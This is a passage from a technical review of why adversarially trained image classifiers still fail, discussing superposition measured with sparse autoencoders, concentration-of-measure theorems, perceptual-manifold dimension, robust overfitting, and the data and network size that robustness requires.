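TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the estimated feature directions, and they usually outnumber the layer's channels several times over. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. If a layer contains more overlapping features, a fixed number of active units should capture less of $h$, so the error should be higher.

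Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet classifiers that had been through adversarial training with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders had eight times as many units as the layer had channels, with 8, 16 or 32 active at once. At each of these three settings, the more robust classifiers had lower reconstruction error. (Gorton and Lewis call the classifiers ResNet18, but the channel counts they list, from 256 to 2,048, are those of the larger ResNet-50.)

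*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The reconstruction error was 1.1293 after adversarial training and 1.1601 after ordinary training on the same text. The 2.7% difference is small but much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. Duplicate channels could plausibly lower it too, although Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause in the networks other than reduced superposition. Carletti and colleagues had found that adversarially trained networks have more channels that nearly duplicate each other, and duplicates leave an autoencoder with less to reconstruct, however much the features overlap. Elimadi found that stronger adversarial training concentrated the variation in GPT-2's activations in fewer directions.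 He counts this as further evidence of simpler representations, but the concentration could also lower the reconstruction error without any change in overlap.

A low error doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the network's own features, either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

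### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and got a result that contradicts the simple account. They computed each unit's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs, then converted the shares into a number of effective features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$$

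Four units with equal shares of the activation count as four effective features. If one unit has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. The measure of superposition is the effective number of features, $F$, divided by the number of channels. In toy models, it correlated strongly with the true amount of superposition ($r = 0.94$).

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers but increased it as much as fourfold in the late ones. The increase disappeared when the network had a quarter of its normal width. The pattern was similar in small networks trained on simpler images, where adversarial training increased the number of effective features up to twofold when there were two classes and reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. Bereska and colleagues conclude that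 a network with spare capacity gains features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity loses features.

This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose classifiers had to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes and so had less spare capacity. The best CIFAR-10 models are much wider than a ResNet-18 and have only ten classes, so they probably resemble the networks that gain features. If so, the CIFAR-10 models did not become robust by storing fewer features.

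More features don't always mean more overlap, though. A layer with 512 channels could go from 50 effective features to 200 and still keep them all at right angles. Bereska and colleagues also warn that their counts depend on the autoencoder and are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute numbers. They trained with perturbation budgets from 0.1 to 0.3, far above the usual 8/255 (about 0.03) if they measured pixel values on the same scale.

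### Reducing overlap in a real classifier

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it makes the network more robust. Stevinson and colleagues partly solved this problem by training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. The feature directions in this layer are the weights $w_k$ for each class, and making the layer narrower forces the ten directions to overlap more. The table gives the average size of the overlap, measured by cosine similarity, and the accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 2/255.

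| Dimensions before the output | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With ten dimensions, the overlap is close to the 0.11 that ten evenly spread class directions would have. Yet accuracy under attack is only 2.3 points higher than with two dimensions, and that gain comes from better clean accuracy. The attack fooled the network on a larger share of the images it had classified correctly, about 85% with ten dimensions compared with about 80% with two.

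Overlap did affect how the attacks changed the evidence for other classes. When an attack changed "truck" to "car," for example, it also lowered the evidence for "horse" and raised it for "ship." The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well with two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly with ten (0.16). Attacks seem to exploit overlap where it exists and succeed by other means where it doesn't. This fits Stevinson and colleagues' conclusion that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

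The experiment changed only the last layer, so overlap in earlier layers could still have caused many of the errors. The experiment also didn't include any adversarially trained networks. Overlap might matter more in a robust network, where adversarial training has already blocked easier attacks.

### What overlap predicts for the remaining errors

If overlap causes the remaining errors, they should be hard to remove without a trade-off. A network can reduce overlap only by adding dimensions, arranging its features more safely, or dropping features, which may lower its clean accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures also let many tiny effects add up, but these mixtures are left over from training, and a network can remove them without losing anything useful.

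Any harmful overlap on CIFAR-10 is probably not between the class directions, because a WideResNet-28-10 has 640 dimensions before the output and only ten classes to separate. An ImageNet ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions for 1,000 classes, so some overlap between class directions is unavoidable.

If overlap causes the remaining failures, an attack should produce moderate changes in many channels rather than extreme values in single channels. In the example with 100 features, the attack moves the target feature by 1.0, but this change is spread over 20 channels, so each moves by only about 0.25. A typical channel value would be about 0.5 on a natural input with five features at a value of 1. Yan and colleagues measured similarly widespread activity in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Fragile features could also produce this pattern, so it doesn't favor overlap as the cause.

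Gorton and Lewis found that PGD attacks activate many more features. In the last block of their classifier, the average number of active autoencoder units rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, and to only 128 under a one-step attack. The increase under PGD would be expected if attacks exploit interference, but an autoencoder may also need more units to describe any activations unlike those it was trained on.

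Overlap could also explain why attacks on one adversarially trained network often affect others. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifier, the share of attacks that worked on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the training data forced the networks to arrange their features more similarly. But attacks would also be expected to transfer between networks that share fragile features, so transfer alone does not show that overlap is the cause.

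A more specific prediction concerns the exact shape of an attack. In the toy classifier, the most effective way to change class $j$ into class $k$ is to change each input feature $i$ in proportion to

$$v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$$

PGD produced nearly this pattern on its own, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Researchers could look for the same pattern in successful attacks on an adversarially trained classifier, using a sparse autoencoder to estimate the feature directions in the classifier's earlier layers. A close match would be much better evidence for overlap than any measurement so far. Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of adversarial training on feature geometry to future work.

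## Does each class take up too much of the input space?

In an ordinary network, almost any input is close to images that the network confidently assigns to any class you choose. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) argues that adversarial examples exist mainly because the region for each class spreads through far too much of the input space, and that adversarial training shrinks this region only partly. Networks with smaller regions, by the paper's measure, are more robust. But this is a correlation, and the measure depends on where the search for images starts and on how confident the network tends to be. This explanation also accounts for the failures of ordinary networks much better than the remaining failures of robust ones.

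### Why errors could be close to everything

An older version of the argument applies to any classifier that makes mistakes, however it was trained. Suppose the data come from a Gaussian distribution with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with standard deviation 1, so that a typical point is about 55 from the center. Suppose also that a classifier misclassifies the 1% of points that lie beyond a flat boundary 2.33 from the center. Then half of all points are within 2.33 of an error, and 99% are within 4.65, which is less than a tenth of the typical distance from the center.

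No other arrangement of the errors would help. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the theorem behind this, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all regions with the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least when it expands by a fixed distance. If a region has probability $\alpha$, the region within $\varepsilon$ of it has a probability of at least

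$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \varepsilon\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied adversarial examples using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network to tell which sphere a point was on. It made no errors on 20 million random points, yet PGD found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

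They proved that for an error rate $\mu$ in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can't be much more than $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Greater accuracy therefore adds little distance unless the error rate reaches zero. Zero error is possible on this task, because a simpler network with a well-suited design, trained on unlimited data, had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that solves the task almost perfectly, even under attack.

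Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every concentrated distribution, but left open whether images have one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class $c$ to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. The share of the class's images that are either misclassified or within an $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of an adversarial example is at least

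$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where $U_c$ is the highest probability density of the class. If the images of the class were spread evenly over all possible images, $U_c$ would be 1, and more than 99.9% of them would be vulnerable at a distance of 1.

Real images are far from evenly spread. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a class used only half its range, $U_c$ would be $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits, and the bound would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 18. The usual CIFAR-10 budget allows an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 1.7. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 8/255, the bound is negative even when $U_c$ is 1, so it guarantees nothing there either.

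Shafahi and colleagues doubted that dimension was the main problem. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of four identical ones doubles both the image's $\ell_2$ length and the size of the perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the extra pixels make no real difference. Even after adversarial training, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to attack than classifiers for MNIST digits enlarged to about the same number of pixels. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10's photographs.

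### Are real images concentrated?

Human vision is an obvious objection to these theorems. People also receive high-dimensional images and sometimes make mistakes, but *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) points out that people are quite robust. Attacks can fool them too, but usually only with larger changes to the image. Pal and colleagues prove that whether a robust classifier exists depends on whether the data are concentrated in small-volume parts of the input space. "Concentrated" here means nearly the opposite of what it means in the theorems above, since data packed into small regions can leave wide gaps between classes.

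Researchers have tested the theorems on real datasets by looking for the error region that grows least when nearby inputs are added to it. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a region that contained 14% of CIFAR-10 images, and 29% once they expanded it to include every image within 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a similar error rate of 12.7% on clean images, but its error rate under attack was 53%.

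Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces and found a much better region, which contained 5.2% of the images and grew to only 6.3%. At the same budget, the error rate of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench rises from 6.3% to 26.3%, so concentration can't account for most of its errors. Gilmer and colleagues had seen a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed an error region that contained 1% of the digits and lay an average distance of 6.59 away, while the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away.

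Geometry allows these regions, but perhaps no network can learn to make its errors only there. For example, a half-space might contain the brightest images, while a real classifier's errors depend on which classes look alike. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore argues that a realistic limit has to take the labels into account. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses a similar inequality to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but it doesn't cover trained networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that high-dimensional geometry by itself probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

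### The perceptual manifold

The newer account concerns the shape of the network's class regions rather than the distribution of the data. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes natural images as a thin surface in a much larger space. A network can learn to classify images on the surface well and still misclassify points just off it, and many directions lead off the surface.

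Salvatore and colleagues examined what networks do in the rest of the space. They define the perceptual manifold of class $c$ as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%:

$$PM_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To collect samples from this set, they

1. fill an image with random pixel values,
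2. change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the probability of class $c$,
3. reset any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit, and
4. repeat the last two steps until the probability passes 90%.

This amounts to a targeted attack on random noise, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the dimension of the set in two ways.

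The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, it is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the variances along three directions are all 1, the ratio is $9/3 = 3$. If they are 8, 1 and 1, it is $100/66$, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is along one direction.

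The second estimate, like local intrinsic dimensionality, uses distances to neighbors, but only the two nearest. The second neighbor is typically 41% farther away than the first in two dimensions, but only 3.5% farther in 20. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so these estimates for the networks are only lower bounds.

### The ellipsoid model

To show why dimension might matter for robustness, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the perceptual manifold with a filled ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $D$ directions. Each coordinate of its center $c$ and of an input $x$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their squared difference averages $1/6$ in each direction, so if the ellipsoid were a single point, its squared distance from $x$ would be about $3072/6 = 512$.

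In each direction where the ellipsoid has no width, $x$ can't get any closer, which leaves a squared distance of $(D-d)/6$. In the other $d$ directions, only the gap $g$ between $x$ and the ellipsoid's surface counts. Salvatore and colleagues approximated the ellipsoid by a ball with an effective radius $R$, which makes the gap about $g = \sqrt{d/6} - R$, or zero if $R$ is larger than $\sqrt{d/6}$. The average squared distance is then about

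$$\frac{D-d}{6} + g^2$$

They chose the widths so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid had roughly the estimated volume of an ordinary network's perceptual manifold. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. (The formula itself gives about 11 at full dimension, so the ball is a rough approximation there.)

In the model, a random point can be much closer to a high-dimensional region than to a low-dimensional one, but this doesn't show that the region is close enough for an attack. The usual budget allows a squared distance of at most about 3, and both 50 and 11 are well above that.

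### Results for 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, from an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 to the top-ranked WideResNet-94-16. The more robust networks generally had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. The table gives approximate averages over the classes.

| | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbor estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3,060 | at least 500 |
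| Most robust networks | 250 | at least 150 |
| Natural images of one class | 10 | 20 to 24 |

A network can have some adversarial training and still have high ratios. One network with 43.2% robust accuracy had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples still looked like noise. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the ratios were 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some samples from these classes were recognizable animals. Samples from classes with higher ratios mostly still looked like noise.

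The search also had to change the starting noise more in robust networks. The average squared distance from the starting point was close to zero for networks with the highest-dimensional manifolds and rose to about 600 for those with the lowest-dimensional ones. That is more than the average of 512 between two random noise images. These figures are upper bounds on the distance needed to reach 90% confidence, since the search may not have found the nearest point.

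On ImageNet, the perceptual manifolds of an ordinary ResNet-50 had participation ratios above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, while natural images of one class had a ratio of about 20. More robust ImageNet networks again had lower ratios. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the ratio was above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

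Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they infer that networks confidently assign to each class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They conclude that a network can't become fully robust until its perceptual manifolds are about as low-dimensional as people's.

However, a lower dimension doesn't mean a network has learned the right directions. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation in the samples matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

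### The effect of starting from noise

The participation ratio of 3,060 probably reflects the starting noise more than the shape of the class region. A million images of pure random noise would have a ratio of about 3,063. A tiny change to such an image is enough to make an ordinary network confident about it, so the samples are still almost pure noise. If the search for the same network and class had started from photographs of other classes, equally tiny changes would probably have produced samples with a ratio close to that of photographs, which is about 10.

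For robust networks, the search has to add large patterns that vary in fewer directions, which lowers the ratio. The ratio therefore partly measures how far the search had to move, so some of its correlation with distance comes from the method itself.

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold here has the full 3,072 dimensions. The network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so if an image is above the 90% threshold, all sufficiently similar images are too. The set of images that people would call a cat also has 3,072 dimensions, because people don't notice very small changes to the pixels. That set includes drawings and grainy pictures as well, so the dimension of natural photographs is only a stand-in for the dimension of the human concept. The participation ratio is still a useful measure of spread, but we can't calculate a region's volume from it.

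Two classes can't both have a probability above 90%, so the ten regions don't overlap, and on average each takes up at most a tenth of the space. The direct evidence is that an ordinary network's regions are close to almost every noise image, and the older theorems show that even a region with very little volume can be close to almost every point in the space.

### The effect of the confidence threshold

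The 90% confidence threshold is much stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about natural test images, while robust ones average 60% to 70% on those they classify correctly. A typical frog photograph therefore lies inside an ordinary network's "frog" manifold but outside a robust network's. The samples from a robust network have unusually high confidence for that network, and a search for such images would have to go farther than in an ordinary network even if both had the same class boundaries.

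Confidence can also change without any change in robustness. If one class's logit exceeds each of the nine others by 2, its probability is about 45%. Multiplying all the logits by 3 raises it to about 98%, which moves the image into the perceptual manifold. The true robust accuracy stays the same because no prediction changes. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold at its typical confidence on natural images, or use the nearest image that the network assigns to the class, regardless of confidence.

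The CLIP experiment raises the same concern. It required a similarity score of 0.6 between image and caption, but natural photographs usually score only about 0.3 with simple captions.

### Does this explain the remaining failures?

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search starting from natural images, because robustness depends on distances from such images. These distances correlated strongly with those from noise and were consistently slightly smaller. The correlation supports using distances from noise to rank networks, although they show the comparison only for the "truck" class.

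The large distances are harder to reconcile with the remaining failures. In the most robust networks, the average squared distance to a perceptual manifold is in the hundreds, but an attack within a squared distance of 3 still succeeds on some images the network would otherwise classify correctly. For the top-ranked model, this is about one test image in five. These images must be unusually close to a class boundary, and we can infer little about them from an average distance to a 90% confidence region. The account fits ordinary networks better, because an attack can make them assign nearly any image to nearly any class.

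The correlation across networks doesn't establish causation, because adversarial training could both improve robustness and lower the participation ratio without one causing the other. The 18 networks also differ in size, training data and training method. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of them was trained to have a low-dimensional perceptual manifold. Training a network that way and checking whether its robust accuracy improves would be a much stronger test. A simpler test would be whether attacks on a single network end most often in the classes with the highest-dimensional manifolds.

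Earlier work with two of the same researchers found the opposite trend in networks trained without attacks. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through the input space and searched each one for an image that the network assigned to a chosen class with at least 50% probability. If slices of dimension $d^*$ are just large enough to contain such an image, the class region has an effective dimension of about $3072 - d^*$. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet, the effective dimension was above 3,000 for every class.

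Class regions were even higher-dimensional in networks that were wider, trained on more data, or more robust to random noise and other image corruptions. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they measure dimension differently and resisting random noise is different from resisting attacks. But a smaller class region is evidently not better in every respect.

Fort and colleagues also give a participation ratio of about 260 for natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, compared with about 10 in the 2026 paper. The 260 figure is probably wrong or calculated differently, because they also report that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, which limits the ratio to at most $98/0.9^2$, or about 121. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match natural images, and much of the case for a remaining mismatch on CIFAR-10 would disappear. The 2026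 paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy, and there seems to be no published reply to it yet.

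## Are data, network size or training to blame?

Data, network size and training probably all contribute to the remaining failures, and the evidence is strongest for data. Adversarially trained networks can classify nearly all their attacked training images correctly and still fail on about half of the attacked test images. For the top CIFAR-10 model, scaling laws imply that an unlimited network and unlimited synthetic images would raise robust accuracy from about 74% to 84%, and that perfectly realistic images would raise it to about 90%. We can't tell from these laws how much of the last 10 points is due to the training method.

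### Does a robust classifier exist?

A perfectly robust classifier can exist only if images of different classes are more than twice the attack budget apart. Otherwise, attacks on two images from different classes could produce the same image, which would need two different labels.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images from different classes in four datasets. The two most similar CIFAR-10 training images from different classes still differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. On SVHN, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images, the smallest distance was three times the budget.

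They then proved that a robust classifier exists for any data separated like this: one that assigns each input to the class with the closest member. An attack within the budget leaves a CIFAR-10 image at most 0.031 from its own class and at least $0.212 - 0.031 = 0.181$ from any other, so it can't change the predicted class.

This classifier requires every image of each class, including the test images, so a network may not be able to learn it from 50,000 examples. The distances are also measured only between photographs. Some of Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images look like another class, and if they count as members of it, the classes aren't fully separated.

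Yang and colleagues concluded that current training methods are at fault. The three most robust methods they tested all had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap for two of them.

### The gap between training and test images

The gap between training and test accuracy is much larger for attacked images than for clean ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly. It correctly classified about 87% of clean test images but only 47% of attacked ones.

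If a network fits its attacked training images, it is large enough to do so and training has found suitable weights. Its failure on test images must then be a failure to generalize, which suggests that there is too little data or that the training method picks the wrong solution among the many that fit. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, came to a similar conclusion with networks whose outputs can't change by more than their inputs do. These networks could also fit the training set robustly, and could generalize well without robustness, but had difficulty generalizing robustly.

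Longer training can widen the gap. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) calls this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell by about eight percentage points. The table compares the most robust checkpoint with the final one, under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet).

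| Dataset | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy at best robust point | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so anyone tracking only clean accuracy would miss the problem. The ImageNet results varied a lot between training rounds.

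The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, tracked robust accuracy on them, and kept the version of the network that scored best. This recovered nearly all of the lost robust accuracy. It also removed the apparent advantage of TRADES over standard adversarial training. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy using a network saved early in training, and standard adversarial training reached 57.7% under the same attack when Rice and colleagues stopped it early too.

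Penalizing large weights, cutting a square out of training images, and blending pairs of images did no better at the end of training than early stopping alone. Wider networks were more robust, but still lost accuracy late in training. The one clear improvement came from adding 500,000 extra images labeled by an ordinary classifier. With early stopping, this raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from about 53% to 59.8%.

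Later work addressed overfitting in several ways. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites methods that smooth the network during training and others that give different treatment to the attacked images responsible for overfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues, in their scaling-law runs, trained the network on almost every synthetic image only once, which left it little opportunity to memorize any of them.

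### Why robustness may need more data

Schmidt and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show that robustness can require more data regardless of the network or training method. Each input has $d$ entries and belongs to one of two classes. It is the class mean, $\theta$ or $-\theta$, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry.

Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma = 5$. One entry of an input is weak evidence of its class, but all the entries together identify the class almost perfectly. The simplest way to learn from a single sample is to multiply it by its label (1 or −1) and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The score for a new input then averages 10,000 in favor of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right about 99.99% of the time.

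Most of each weight is noise, however, and the weights have an average size of about 4.07. An attacker who can move every entry by 0.25 lowers the score by about $10{,}000 \times 4.07 \times 0.25 \approx 10{,}200$. This exceeds the average lead, so robust accuracy falls below 50%. Averaging four samples halves the noise in the weights. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and robust accuracy is above 99.9%.

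For larger problems the difference grows. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, one sample is still enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. To get 99% robust accuracy, it is enough to have

$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

samples, where $c$ is a constant, as long as the budget isn't too small or too large. With 100 times as many dimensions, one would need about 10 times as many samples. They also proved that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ samples, no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing under attack. A bigger network or a better optimizer can't make up for the missing samples, so in this dataset the cause is unambiguous.

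The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of input. In a second artificial dataset, every entry is 1 or −1, and each matches its class with a probability slightly above one half. Again, one sample is enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more for robust accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to 1 or −1 removes small perturbations completely and needs no extra data. MNIST digits are mostly black or white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of training digits needed for robustness. CIFAR-10 photographs have many intermediate values, so rounding would destroy much of the image, and good results on MNIST are therefore weak evidence about photographs.

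Prach and Lampert constructed a more extreme case. Each input has many large features, all 1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign equals the label. The large features also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule that assigns a label to each combination separately. A classifier that reads the tiny feature is always right until an attacker sets that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule.

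With 50,000 training samples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these combinations, and any learner can only guess on the rest. Average robust accuracy is therefore at most about 50.6%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists and ordinary learning is trivial.

Real images don't follow arbitrary rules, so the theorem gives no estimate for CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the pattern there. Networks could still classify the images well using only directions that contain a tiny share of the variation between images. A small perturbation could erase everything in those directions, so robust classifiers can't use this information and have to solve a harder problem. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, more training data reliably increased robust accuracy. Most of their tests used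 networks with provable guarantees and an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, less than a third of the usual budget.

### How large a network might be necessary

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, blame network size, using a construction much like Prach and Lampert's. They prove that a network needs only about $Nd$ parameters to classify $N$ well-separated training images robustly, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 that is about 150 million parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and some smaller networks already classify the training images robustly. But the number of parameters may have to grow exponentially with $d$ to achieve low robust error on new images, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes.

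In the proof, the inputs lie on a grid, and one extra coordinate is slightly above or below one half depending on the label. A linear classifier can read that coordinate, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust network has to store a separate, arbitrary label for nearly every point on the grid. A grid with ten positions along each of 20 dimensions has $10^{20}$ points.

Both theorems, one about data and one about network size, rely on the fact that a rule without any pattern takes a huge dataset to learn and a huge network to store. The labels of natural images do follow patterns, so neither theorem can show whether data or capacity is the limit for them. Li and colleagues also show that if the images lie on a surface with only $k$ dimensions, the required network size grows exponentially with $k$ instead of $d$. $k$ can be much smaller than $d$, and they cite an estimate of about 10 for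 MNIST. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) connects the two problems in another way, by proving that when fitting the training set robustly is much harder than fitting it normally, either robust accuracy has an upper bound, possibly a low one, or robustness doesn't generalize.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a less extreme estimate. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in the input. For a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy training examples more closely than the noise in the labels justifies, they prove that this constant is at least about

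$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to factors that depend on the noise. A network with about $n$ parameters can fit the data but must be very steep. A smooth fit takes about $nd$ parameters.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for random labels. If the data have the concentration property that the older geometric theorems rely on, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that one such function fits $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so for one of them to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

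Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law predicts between 1 and 10 million if the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150. For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest models had at most about a billion. They call these estimates highly speculative, partly because the law concerns fit to the training data and the worst possible slope, not accuracy on attacked test images.

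Wang and colleagues have since reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet with about a billion parameters. So a network well below the predicted size can be fairly robust, although 71% may not be what Bubeck and Sellke meant by good. The law also applies only to networks that fit their training data very closely, and a network trained on more than a billion web images may not fit them that closely. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law doesn't apply when training is stopped early, for the same reason.

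The network size required depends on what is assumed about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to the number of training examples, $n$, may be enough. More and colleagues start from a bound that holds for any distribution, in which the Lipschitz constant grows at least as fast as $n^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so this bound hardly restricts the network.

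More and colleagues try to connect such laws to robust test error, a step that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance $s^2$, and a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ has a squared error of $R$ on its clean training data. For an $\ell_2$ budget $\rho$, the gap between robust test error and robust training error is then at least

$$s^2 - \left(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\right)^2$$

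With $s^2 = 0.04$, $R = 0.01$ and $L\rho = 0.05$, the gap is at least 0.0175. A smooth network that has memorized noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is. But the proof uses only the fact that noise makes clean test error at least $s^2$, so it doesn't explain why attacked images produce a much larger gap than clean ones.

### When the training procedure fails

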